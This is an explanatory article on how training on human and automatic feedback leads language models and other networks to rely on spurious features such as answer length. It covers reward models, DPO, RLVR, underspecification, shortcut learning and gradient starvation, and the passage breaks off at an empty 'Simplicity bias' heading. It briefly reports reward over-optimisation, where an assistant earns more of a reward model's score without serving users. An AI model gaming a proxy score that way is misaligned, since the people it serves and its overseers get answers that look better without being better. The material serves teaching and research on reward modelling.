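# How training on feedback teaches models spurious correlations

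## Training on feedback and the meaning of a spurious correlation

Training on feedback adjusts a machine-learning model so that its outputs fit demonstrations, comparisons between answers, scores, or the results of automatic checks. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. Developers then use feedback to turn it into an assistant that answers questions. In this second stage, the model learns whatever predicts the feedback, including some features that have nothing to do with why an answer was good. The link between such a feature and the feedback is usually called a spurious correlation.

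Suppose an assistant tends to answer factual questions in several sentences when it has the facts and to guess in a few words when it lacks them, so its accurate answers are mostly its long ones. Even if the people who judge the answers care only about accuracy, training on their judgements may teach the model to be accurate, to write long answers, or some mixture of the two.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, gives a real pair like this from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on answers from many language models. The question was who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The second answer was right at the time, but it was also many times longer, written in full sentences, and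 hedged. If a rater picks it because it is right, the recorded choice is equally consistent with a preference for length, full sentences or hedging.

### Training as lowering a loss

A model computes its output from an input by means of a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written $\theta$. A loss function $\ell$ measures how badly the output fits the feedback on one example, and training lowers the average loss over the $n$ examples of the training set:

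$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input and $y_i$ the feedback on it. The usual procedure takes a small batch of examples, calculates how to change each parameter to lower the loss on that batch, moves every parameter a short step that way, and repeats. The formula doesn't include the reason a label is correct. Two parameter settings with the same loss count as equally good, even if one tracks accuracy and the other in effect counts words. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one the procedure finds.

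A model can also reach a low training loss by memorizing its training examples. Developers therefore keep some examples out of training, called the held-out set, and test the model on them afterward. Good performance on this set means that what the model learned carries over to new examples from the same source, though those examples share any quirks of the source.

### Four kinds of feedback

In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model trains to reproduce them. The RLHF Book, a textbook by Nathan Lambert, describes the loss as the same next-token prediction loss used in pretraining, applied to text in question-and-answer form (a token is a word or a piece of one). For a prompt $x$ and a demonstrated answer $y$, the loss is $-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, the sum of the negative log probabilities the model assigns to each token of the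 answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Every token of the answer is a target, so if the writers' accurate answers are padded, the model trains to reproduce the padding as well as the correct information.

Comparisons ask less of people, since judging two answers is often easier than writing an ideal one. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better. Developers then train a reward model, typically a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number $r(x, y)$, to agree with the picks. The standard assumption linking scores to picks is the Bradley–Terry model:

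$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for $y_w$ gives about 73%, and a three-point lead gives about 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Training picks the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant toward answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) established this sequence of demonstrations, reward model and reinforcement learning, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

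Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from the same pairs and skips the separate reward model. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the assistant gives answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the same quantity in the starting model, and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty on drift. The assistant that best trades reward against drift gives each answer with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from the other, which leaves a loss containing only the assistant's own probabilities:

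$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Liu and colleagues describe DPO as maximum likelihood under a Bradley–Terry model, with the reward implicit in the assistant. Lowering the loss makes the whole preferred answer, including its length, more probable relative to the whole rejected one.

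Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the rater with an automatic check. The model produces complete answers, called rollouts, to a problem with a known solution. A program compares each result with the solution and gives a reward of, for example, 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and the update makes the rewarded rollouts more likely. According to the RLHF Book, the name comes from the work on Tülu 3, a family of open language models, in autumn 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made the method popular with its R1 model. In the running example, the program would test only for the right name, not for length, but if long rollouts contain the right name more often, they receive more of the reward. Developers now commonly combine demonstrations, preference training and RLVR in one recipe.

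### Overfitting

Overfitting, in the strict sense, means fitting chance patterns in the training sample, so that a model performs worse on new data from the same source. Lambert describes the sign of overfitting as training accuracy that improves while held-out accuracy on the same task degrades. A reward model that had only memorised which answers the raters liked would show this pattern.

In over-optimisation, the assistant gets better at earning the reward model's score, but the score no longer matches what users want. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, a set of course slides, treats this as a problem with measurement rather than generalisation, because the score can keep rising on validation data too.

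Everyday use of "overfitting" is looser. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academic researchers, warns that complex models have more capacity to "overfit spurious correlations". It illustrates spurious correlations with an old legend in which the US military trained a model to recognise tanks, but the photographs with and without tanks were taken on days with different weather, and the model learned the colour of the sky. That would be a serious failure, but not necessarily overfitting in the strict sense. If the developers had held back some of their own photographs as a test, those would have shown the same weather differences and the model would have passed. Bell and Wang note that in the research literature, too, a model that relies on correlations absent at test time is "said to have overfit". Even Lambert's chapter at one point uses the term for cases where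 the training data is too narrow for the later evaluations.

More data from the same source is a natural remedy for strict overfitting, but it would not have helped the tank model, because the new photos would have had the same correlation between sky and tanks.

### Causal and spurious features

We can tell accuracy and length apart by changing one and leaving the other alone. Cutting the remark about political positions from the long, correct answer about South Africa makes it shorter but no less correct. If we keep the remark and replace the name with a wrong one, the answer becomes worthless, though its length barely changes. A causal feature is a property that changes the true quality when we change it and hold the rest fixed. A spurious feature predicts the label or reward in training, but changing it alone doesn't change the true quality.

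*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) divides the attributes of an answer $A$ to a query $Q$ into causal ones $C(A)$, such as factuality and relevance, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting. It assumes that only the causal attributes affect the true reward, $R^* = f^*(Q, C(A))$. It also assumes that if someone repeated the data collection with other raters or another model writing the answers, the effect of the causal attributes on reward would stay the same, but the correlations between reward and length or formatting might change.

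It is hard to change an answer's length while holding everything else fixed, because the added words may also add content or make the answer less clear. Srivastava and colleagues concede that perfect edits of this kind aren't feasible for text, so they have a language model write approximate ones that change as little else as possible. Length also sometimes improves an answer. A person who asks for a full explanation is worse off with one line, and Lambert mentions Starling Beta, a model whose added length he thinks helped raters. So whether length is spurious depends on the task and the standard of quality. In the running example, the standard is accuracy, which padding does not improve.

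Comparisons alone may not be enough to separate the effects of accuracy and length. Suppose a reward model scores answers as $r = aA + bL$, where $A$ is 1 for an accurate answer and 0 otherwise, and $L$ is length in hundreds of words. If every training pair sets an accurate answer against an inaccurate one exactly 100 words shorter, the difference in score is always $a + b$. A model with $a = 2, b = 0$ and a model with $a = 0, b = 2$ then both give the accurate answer an 88% chance of winning, and more data of this kind cannot distinguish them. But if the accurate answer in a new pair is 100 words shorter than the inaccurate one, the first model still gives it an 88% chance, while the second gives it 12%. This is a special case of Liu and colleagues' general point about reward models, that the data identify only those directions in the parameters that affect differences in reward.

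### Treating a feature as causal

A correlation can be good for prediction without being causal. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon affects both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, so a model that predicts the tide from the brightness might do fairly well. But the model would be no use for controlling the tide, because brightening the night with floodlights would not raise it.

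A language model that has learned to favour long answers is like the person with the floodlights, because it produces the length itself. A model treats a feature as causal if its output or score changes when the feature changes but nothing relevant to quality does. For a reward model, this means that $r(x, y') \neq r(x, y)$ when $y'$ is $y$ with harmless padding. For an assistant, it means writing longer answers after training with no gain in accuracy. This definition concerns only behaviour, so the model need not hold or state any belief about what makes answers good. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) sets the corresponding standard for a sound reward model, "causal invariance", which means that the score should be insensitive to non-causal attributes of the prompt and answer.

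*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a simulation to show how a reward model can fail that standard even when length and quality are not perfectly correlated. A hidden variable, user engagement, drives both the quality of an answer's content and its length. The simulation is set up so that length has no effect on preference. The reward model receives the exact length but only a noisy measurement of quality. Length therefore carries some information about quality that the measurement misses, and the fitted model gives length a weight $\hat{w}_L$. Adding $\Delta L$ units of length without changing the content then raises the reward by $\hat{w}_L \cdot \Delta L$. The simulation was built to produce this result, so it doesn't measure how large the effect is in real reward models, but it does show that a reward model can learn to reward length even when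 raters have no preference for it.

### The dispute over the word "spurious"

Statisticians call a correlation "spurious" when it is not causal, whether it comes from coincidence or from a third variable that affects both variables. Machine-learning researchers mostly use the word in other ways. Bell and Wang searched for papers on spurious correlations, spurious features and shortcuts, and classified 287 of them by how each explained what was wrong with the correlation. A paper could fall into more than one category.

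| What a model should use | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations that generalise to unseen data | 126 | 44% |
| Correlations relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| Correlations that do no harm | 80 | 28% |
| Correlations a human would use | 53 | 18% |
| Causal relationships | 12 | 4% |

These standards can lead to different conclusions about the same feature. Length is spurious by the relevance standard because it has no bearing on whether a president's name is correct. Whether it generalises depends on where the assistant is used next, and it will seem to generalise as long as accurate answers continue to be long. A hurried human judge might well rely on length too, in which case it is acceptable by the human standard.

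In *The Clever Hans Mirage*, Ye and colleagues (2024) formally define a spurious correlation as an association between a class label and an attribute that is "non-predictive" of it, where the same attribute can occur with more than one label. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, object that this leaves out cases where the attribute and the label coincide perfectly, and that the strength of a correlation should not decide whether it is spurious. The objection seems right. In the pairs above where the accurate answer was always 100 words longer, length was dangerous because it predicted the winner every time.

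Steinmann and colleagues instead call a correlation spurious when it links the target to a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. They sort these correlations by origin. Some are "world-induced". In the real world, waterbirds appear against water more often than landbirds do, so a classifier can go by the background. Others are "sampling-induced", as when only the waterbird photographs in a collection happen to carry a photographer's signature. They say a shortcut results when a model bases its decisions on either kind. They accept that relevance depends on the chosen task. If the aim were to sort birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the plumage spurious.

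Here, a feature's correlation with the label or reward is "spurious" if the feature predicts the label or reward in training, but changing the feature alone does not change true quality. This interventional definition is stricter than some usage. Bell and Wang, discussing systems that detect abusive comments, call the correlation between abuse and mentions of minority groups non-spurious because it is real and stable. It is spurious under the interventional definition, because replacing the name of one group with another in a friendly comment does not make the comment abusive. Someone still has to judge what makes an answer good, but once they have, an edited answer can help to settle whether length contributes to quality.

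The interventional sense also doesn't specify how a feature came to predict the label. The link may be a chance correlation, which is present in a finite sample but absent from the source, or a population-level correlation, which holds throughout the source and persists however much more data is drawn from it. The two origins that Steinmann and colleagues describe both produce population-level correlations. They exclude chance correlations by assuming that the sample faithfully reflects the distorted distribution it came from.

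## Chance patterns in a sample and lasting patterns in the data source

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 comparisons between pairs of answers and notices that answers with a semicolon won more often than they lost. Semicolons don't make an answer better, so the link is spurious. It may be a chance correlation, meaning that the winning answers in this batch just happened to contain more semicolons. In that case, the link would probably disappear in another 1,000 comparisons. It may instead be a population-level correlation, which would still appear in another million comparisons. This could happen if the writers who check their facts also punctuate formally.

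### How large a chance correlation gets

The sample correlation $r$ between a feature and the label runs from −1 to 1. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) states that when the two are independent and normally distributed, $r^2$ follows a Beta distribution with parameters $1/2$ and $(n-2)/2$, where $n$ is the number of examples. Its mean is $1/(n-1)$, so the typical size of $r$ is about $1/\sqrt{n}$. For 1,000 comparisons that is about 0.03, which is too small to matter much.

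But an answer has a great many properties, including every word it might contain, and a model can respond to any of them. Take $p$ irrelevant features that are independent of each other. For large $n$, each sample correlation is roughly normal with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the probability that it exceeds some size $t$ falls off roughly as $e^{-nt^2/2}$. About $p\,e^{-nt^2/2}$ of the features should then exceed $t$, and the largest correlation lies near the point where that number drops to one:

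$$p\,e^{-nt^2/2} = 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln p}{n}}$$

With 1,000 comparisons and 10,000 irrelevant features, this gives 0.136. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, derive a sharper version that replaces $2\ln p$ with $2\ln p - \ln\ln p$, which gives 0.127. With 100,000 comparisons, the result is ten times smaller, about 0.013.

Suppose that only one of the two answers in every comparison has the feature. A correlation of 0.127 then means that the answer with the feature won about 564 times out of 1,000. Coin tosses would average 500 wins, with a typical deviation of 16. The feature has this correlation only because it is the luckiest of 10,000, but anyone who looked at it alone would think it mattered. With 100,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, the luckiest feature would be on the winning side about 50.6% of the time.

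The largest correlation depends on the number of features only through its logarithm, so going from 10,000 features to 100 million raises it from 0.127 to just 0.18. Small samples are a much bigger problem. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) simulates 60 examples with 800 or 6,400 unrelated variables and finds that the largest correlation with the first variable grows with the number of variables. The formula gives roughly 0.4 for 800 variables and 0.5 for 6,400.

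A model can also fit chance patterns much more closely by adding features together. Fan and colleagues show that for independent features, $n$ times the squared correlation of the best combination of $s$ features has approximately the same distribution as the sum of the $s$ largest among $p$ squared standard normal variables. With 1,000 examples and 10,000 irrelevant features, the best combination of ten has a correlation of about 0.35.

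Fan and colleagues apply the idea to gene-activity measurements from 90 people, trying to predict the activity of one gene from 47,292 other measurements. A standard selection method picked 25 of these, which in combination had a correlation of 0.92 with the gene's activity. A slightly smaller selection of 23 had a correlation of 0.91, but they estimate that the best 23 from a pool of irrelevant measurements would typically reach 0.99. Of the selections they report, only those with two or three measurements had a higher correlation than chance would typically produce. A correlation below that level is no evidence that the chosen genes matter, though it doesn't prove that they are irrelevant.

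### Why a flexible learner picks out lucky features

Consider a model that predicts the label as a weighted sum of features, $\sum_j w_j x_j$. Scale the features and the label to have mean 0 and variance 1, start every weight at zero, and train on squared error. The direction that lowers the loss fastest is then

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}\bigg|_{w=0} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_{ij}\,y_i = 2r_j$$

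The first step therefore moves each weight in proportion to that feature's sample correlation. The calculation does not distinguish chance correlations from those with an underlying reason. Among thousands of irrelevant features, those with the strongest chance correlations gain the most weight.

Giving the feature with the largest chance correlation a weight of 0.127 lowers the squared error on the training set by $0.127^2$, or 1.6%. On new data the feature has no relation to the label, so the same weight raises the error by 1.6%. Using the ten features with the largest chance correlations together lowers the training error by about 13% and raises the error on new data by about as much. This is overfitting in the strict sense, and measuring the error on a held-out set reveals it.

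Holding out data does not always keep the lucky features out of the model, though. One simulation by Fan and colleagues had 160 examples and 400 features, only four of which affected the outcome. A selection method tuned by cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of the data to find the settings that predict best, kept all four real features along with 31 that had no effect on the outcome. Many features were correlated with each other, so some of the 31 may have stood in for real ones. Stopping once the fit no longer beat the chance benchmark cut the selection from 35 features to 15, including all four real ones.

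A neural network builds its own features during training rather than starting from a fixed list, and there is no agreed way to count how many it could have built. For such a model, the formula shows how chance correlations depend on the amount of data but can't give their exact size.

### Two rules that tie on all the data

A population-level correlation does not depend on chance in the sample. Suppose that in the running example's data source, accurate answers are always long and inaccurate ones are always short. A developer collects 1,000 labelled answers. Under one rule, an answer is good if it is accurate, and under another, it is good if it is long.

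| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | 500 answers. Both rules: good | 0 answers. Accuracy rule: good. Length rule: bad |
| **Inaccurate** | 0 answers. Accuracy rule: bad. Length rule: good | 500 answers. Both rules: bad |

The accuracy rule and the length rule both get all 1,000 answers right. Holding out 200 of them for a test doesn't distinguish the rules, because the held-out answers fall into the same two cells. The rules give different results only on answers from the two empty cells. On a test with equal numbers of answers in all four cells, the accuracy rule would still get every answer right, and the length rule would get half of them right.

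The coincidence can cause problems even when it is imperfect. If 25 answers fall in each of the two off-diagonal cells and 475 in each of the others, the length rule scores 95% in training and should score about 95% on a held-out set from the same source. The held-out score correctly estimates how well the rule works on this source, but not how well it would work elsewhere.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features separated the stars from the moons: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers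 moved the shapes, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the positions.

Geirhos and colleagues have a term for each kind of pattern. "Overfitting features" work on the training pictures but fail on new pictures from the same source. "Shortcut features" work on both but fail on pictures from a different source. The researchers add that making a dataset orders of magnitude larger does not remove the opportunities for shortcuts, because large datasets contain systematic biases too.

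### Underspecification

When many rules fit the data equally well, something other than the data determines which one the developer gets. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

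The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a simulated epidemic. A standard model has two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ that a person stays infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine only that difference. For instance, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ both give growth of 0.2 per day and fit the early data equally well. But in the first case about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 5%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model, the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude depending on the starting value of $D$.

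In one genetics example, researchers built 1,000 linear models to predict pressure inside the eye. Many genetic variants occur in clusters so highly correlated that any one variant can represent the rest, and each model used a different set of representatives. The models performed similarly on British test data. Their performance varied far more on people the study classed as non-British, and a model's rank on the British data was a poor predictor of its rank on the non-British data (a rank correlation of 0.135).

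Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a neural network that classifies images, differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. They all scored close to 75.9% on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and ordinary accuracy did little to predict which copies would do better. On photographs of objects in unusual settings, the standard deviation was only about twice that on ordinary photographs.

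Every copy did badly on the pixelated photographs, however. The average score was 19.7%, a drop of 56 points, and the differences between seeds were small by comparison. The experiment shows that the ordinary test leaves some behaviour undetermined, but most of this failure came from something all the copies had in common.

D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, an early language model, five times with different seeds, and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The resulting 100 models agreed about equally well with human ratings, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a woman is walking" or to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these ratings and the actual share of women in each profession in the United States was about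 0.3 for some models and 0.7 for others. The same training data and method could therefore produce models that relied on gender stereotypes to very different degrees, even though they scored about the same on the standard test.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish these ties from what they call structural failures, in which a model that uses the spurious feature predicts better on the training source than any sound model could. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they thought were cancerous, partly on the basis of information that wasn't in the photograph, so a model that ignored the ink would have scored worse on data from that source. In a tie, a sound model with an equally good score exists, but the training procedure may not return it. Models retrained with different seeds should therefore share the same defect if the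 failure is structural, but may differ if there is a tie.

### How the term acquired its meanings

The first correlation to be called "spurious" was a lasting one. In 1897 the statistician Karl Pearson warned about ratios that share a denominator. Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* illustrates the problem with measurements of three bones of the human skeleton, grouped in threes at random. The lengths $x$, $y$ and $z$ are then unrelated, but the ratios $x/z$ and $y/z$ are correlated because a large $z$ makes both small. If each length varies by the same small fraction $v$ around its mean, each ratio has a variance of $2v^2$, of which $v^2$ comes from the shared $z$. The correlation between the ratios is therefore 0.5, and measuring more bones would confirm that figure.

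Pearson also described correlations that come from pooling different groups. *Pearson's Shock*, a lecture slide by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, quotes him on "a mixture of heterogeneous groups" that shows a correlation though none of the groups does. This can easily happen with feedback. Suppose that 80% of answers on familiar topics are accurate and 80% are long, that both figures are 20% on obscure topics, and that length and accuracy are unrelated within each kind of topic. In a pool with equal numbers of answers from each, 68% of the long answers are accurate but only 32% of the short ones are.

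In this example the correlation disappears once the topic is held fixed. In 1954 Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, argued that such a result shows a correlation is spurious only when combined with assumptions about which variables affect which. Suppose instead that writing at length leads a model to work through more steps, and that the steps make it more accurate. Holding the number of steps fixed would again remove the correlation, but length would be a real cause of accuracy. The numbers could look the same in both cases. The interventional definition of a spurious feature developed from Simon's causal reading.

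Calude and Longo (2016), in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, use "spurious" in a much narrower sense, for correlations that would also appear in a randomly generated database. They were answering the claim that with enough data, correlations make scientific theories unnecessary. Their argument rests on theorems showing that any large enough collection must contain some order. For example, the string 01100110 has no three evenly spaced digits that are all the same. Adding a 0 at the end gives evenly spaced zeros at positions 1, 5 and 9, and adding a 1 gives evenly spaced ones at positions 3, 6 and 9. Every string of nine binary digits contains such a pattern, including strings produced by coin tosses.

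Calude and Longo conclude that more data brings more meaningless correlations. This is compatible with the formula for the largest chance correlation, which gives a smaller value as examples are added, because the formula takes a fixed list of features and measures each over all the examples. Calude and Longo allow any pattern anywhere in the data, even one that involves only a few entries. Their claim that most correlations are spurious seems too strong. They support it by showing that most long strings are random when every possible string counts equally, but real databases are not drawn that way. Still, their theorems are a good reason not to treat a pattern as meaningful merely because it turned up in a very large dataset.

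### More data, fresh splits and shifted tests

| | Chance correlation | Population-level correlation |
|---|---|---|
| **More data from the same source** | Shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ | Settles at its true value |
| **Fresh split from the same source** | Usually disappears, and the model's score drops | Remains, and the score holds up |
| **Shifted test set that separates feature and label** | Little further loss | The score drops |

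More data can make a population-level correlation more harmful. If the spurious feature improves prediction on the source, as the ink marks did, a larger sample lets the model estimate more precisely how much to rely on it. If two rules predict equally well on the source, more examples from it won't break the tie. Researchers have proved a related result for preference learning with unlimited data.

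A fresh split works only if the held-out examples played no part in choosing the model. Suppose a developer trains 100 reward models that all have a true accuracy of 70% and tests each on the same 1,000 comparisons. If their errors are independent, the top score will be about 73.6% by luck alone. Choosing the top scorer therefore lets chance correlations in the test set influence which model is selected.

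Held-out data can also share a chance pattern with the training data if both come from the same raters. For example, raters in general might be evenly divided on bullet points, while most of the 20 raters a company hired happen to like them. This is a chance pattern in a small sample of raters. If the developer splits the comparisons at random, the same raters appear in both sets, so the preference for bullet points shows up in the held-out set just as it would if raters in general shared it. Comparisons from newly hired raters would expose the pattern.

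When a model scores well on a test split that was not used during development, chance is unlikely to explain its score, but the model may still depend on a feature like length. To find out, developers need a set of examples in which length does not predict accuracy, which they can collect from a different source or create by editing existing examples.

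## Why training favours the easier of two predictive features

When a causal and a spurious feature predict the training labels equally well, the model often learns the spurious one. Geirhos and colleagues, who ran the experiment with stars and moons, sort a network's possible decision rules by how far each one keeps working:

| Kind of rule | Training data | New data, same source | Data from a different source | Example |
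|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Uninformative** | Fails | Fails | Fails | Call any picture with a white pixel a star |
| **Overfitting** | Works | Fails | Fails | Memorise each training picture |
| **Shortcut** | Works | Works | Fails | Go by position |
| **Intended** | Works | Works | Works | Go by shape |

The taxonomy doesn't explain why the network learned position when shape predicted the label just as well. Part of the reason is that Geirhos and colleagues used a network with separate weights for every pixel. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the image, could not have taken this shortcut. How easy a feature is to learn therefore depends on the learner as well as the data.

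### Texture and hospital markings

In ordinary photographs, an object's shape and its surface texture both predict the right label. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images in which the two cues disagreed, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People and networks then sorted the images into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either cue, 95.9% of people's matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs.

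Texture was nearly enough for the original task. A modified network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five predictions for 70% of ImageNet photographs. The researchers then repainted the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures based its answers on shape rather than texture 81% of the time, which shows that the network could learn to use shape even though ImageNet hadn't required it.

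More recently, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argued in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that forcing networks to choose between conflicting cues is a confounded way to measure which cues they rely on. They instead suppressed shape, texture and colour in a controlled way and found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning small pieces of outline. Modern architectures and training methods substantially reduced that reliance. The name "texture bias" was probably too simple, but both experiments found that networks relied on local detail.

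The second case, from medicine, is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. About 34% of the scans from Mount Sinai showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Indiana. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

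A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH scans reached 0.931 on new scans from the same two systems, but only 0.815 on scans from Indiana. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH scans by hospital alone gave 0.861. The hospital was also easy to recognise. Another network identified it correctly for more than 99.9% of the scans from these two systems, partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Most other regions of the image also indicated the hospital.

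Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the correlation. They drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, always with 5% pneumonia overall. When both halves had the same pneumonia rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new scans from those two systems and 0.732 on scans from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new scans from the two systems and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but the rise is clear. The researchers distinguish this from ordinary overfitting because all the scores came from held-out scans.

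In the X-ray case, knowing the hospital really did help predict the label. That makes the case closer to the structural failures that D'Amour and colleagues describe than to a tie between equally predictive features, which needs a different explanation.

### How the larger feature takes most of the weight

Suppose every good answer in the training data is both accurate and long, and every bad one is inaccurate and short. Accuracy is a feature of size 1, so it is $+1$ for accurate answers and $-1$ for inaccurate ones. Length is a feature of size 2, at $+2$ or $-2$. The model computes a score $s = w_L x_L + w_A x_A$, with both weights starting at zero. With $y = +1$ for a good answer and $-1$ for a bad one, logistic regression lowers the loss $\log(1 + e^{-ys})$. Each training step changes the weights by

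$$\Delta w_L = \eta\,\sigma(-ys)\cdot 2, \qquad \Delta w_A = \eta\,\sigma(-ys)\cdot 1$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(-ys)$ is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong label. At the start this probability is 50%. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step takes the length weight to 0.1 and the accuracy weight to 0.05. The probability of the wrong label drops to about 44%, so the second step adds 0.088 and 0.044. Both updates contain the same factor, which keeps the weights in the ratio 2 to 1 for as long as training lasts.

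If the weights are $2k$ on length and $k$ on accuracy, length contributes $2 \times 2k = 4k$ to a good answer's score and accuracy contributes $k$, so length supplies 80% of it. If the correlation is reversed at test time, a short, accurate answer scores $-4k + k = -3k$ and a long, inaccurate one scores $4k - k = 3k$, so the model labels the first bad and the second good. It mislabels every answer, although accuracy alone would have been enough to label them all correctly.

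A feature's share of the score grows with the square of its size. If length had size 3, it would supply 90% of the score. In this small model, size depends on the units the developer picks, so halving the unit of length would double the size of the length feature. In a neural network, the architecture and any earlier training instead determine how strongly each feature shows up.

The same calculation applies to a reward model that scores answers by a weighted sum of features, because the Bradley–Terry loss is then logistic regression on the difference between two answers' features.

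The larger feature also slows the learning of the smaller one. After 1,000 steps in the example, the accuracy weight is about 1.24, but it would have reached about 4.57 without length in the data. The model with both features already gives the right label a probability of 99.8%, so each step changes the accuracy weight about 250 times less than the first step did.

Researchers call this gradient starvation, after the gradient, the calculation that determines how each weight changes. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for a related case, in which common features slow the learning of rarer ones. Under the general definition in *Gradient Starvation* (2020), one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. "Features" here are the main directions in which the network's output responds to changes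 in its parameters, and they need not match anything a person would name.

The paper proves that starvation occurs when one feature is stronger than the other and the two partly overlap in the training examples. The proof covers two classes, two features, and a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its parameters. In a separate experiment with an ordinary small network, the researchers shifted two groups of points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them. The network used both coordinates before the shift but only one afterwards. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods against overfitting did not make it use both again.

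One test used handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9, but the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels, so a model that recognised every digit would score only 75%. Colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in training and 10% in the test. A normally trained network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% on the test. On grey images, the same method scored 73.0%.

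This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of ease, because colour also predicted the training labels better than shape did. But a penalty on very confident outputs raised the test score to 68.4%, even though the network still learned colour. This would be expected if early confidence had been holding back the learning of shape. The score is somewhat inflated because the researchers tuned the settings on the test environment.

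The paper also borrows a thought experiment about a chess book that marks the best move in each position with a red arrow. A learner can get every position in the book right by following the arrows. The authors argue that learning the arrows does no harm in itself, but a learner who follows them has no errors left from which to learn chess.

Networks trained on squared error show a similar pattern. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) split the error of a very wide network into separate directions. The error in direction $i$ shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, where $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the network responds in that direction. If one direction has four times the $\lambda$ of another, its error has fallen to 2% when the other's is still at 37%. Lim and colleagues prove for linear networks that a direction shared by more of the training examples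 gets a larger $\lambda$. The network therefore quickly learns a shortcut that most examples share, and the shortcut can keep a larger influence on the output after training.

### Simplicity bias

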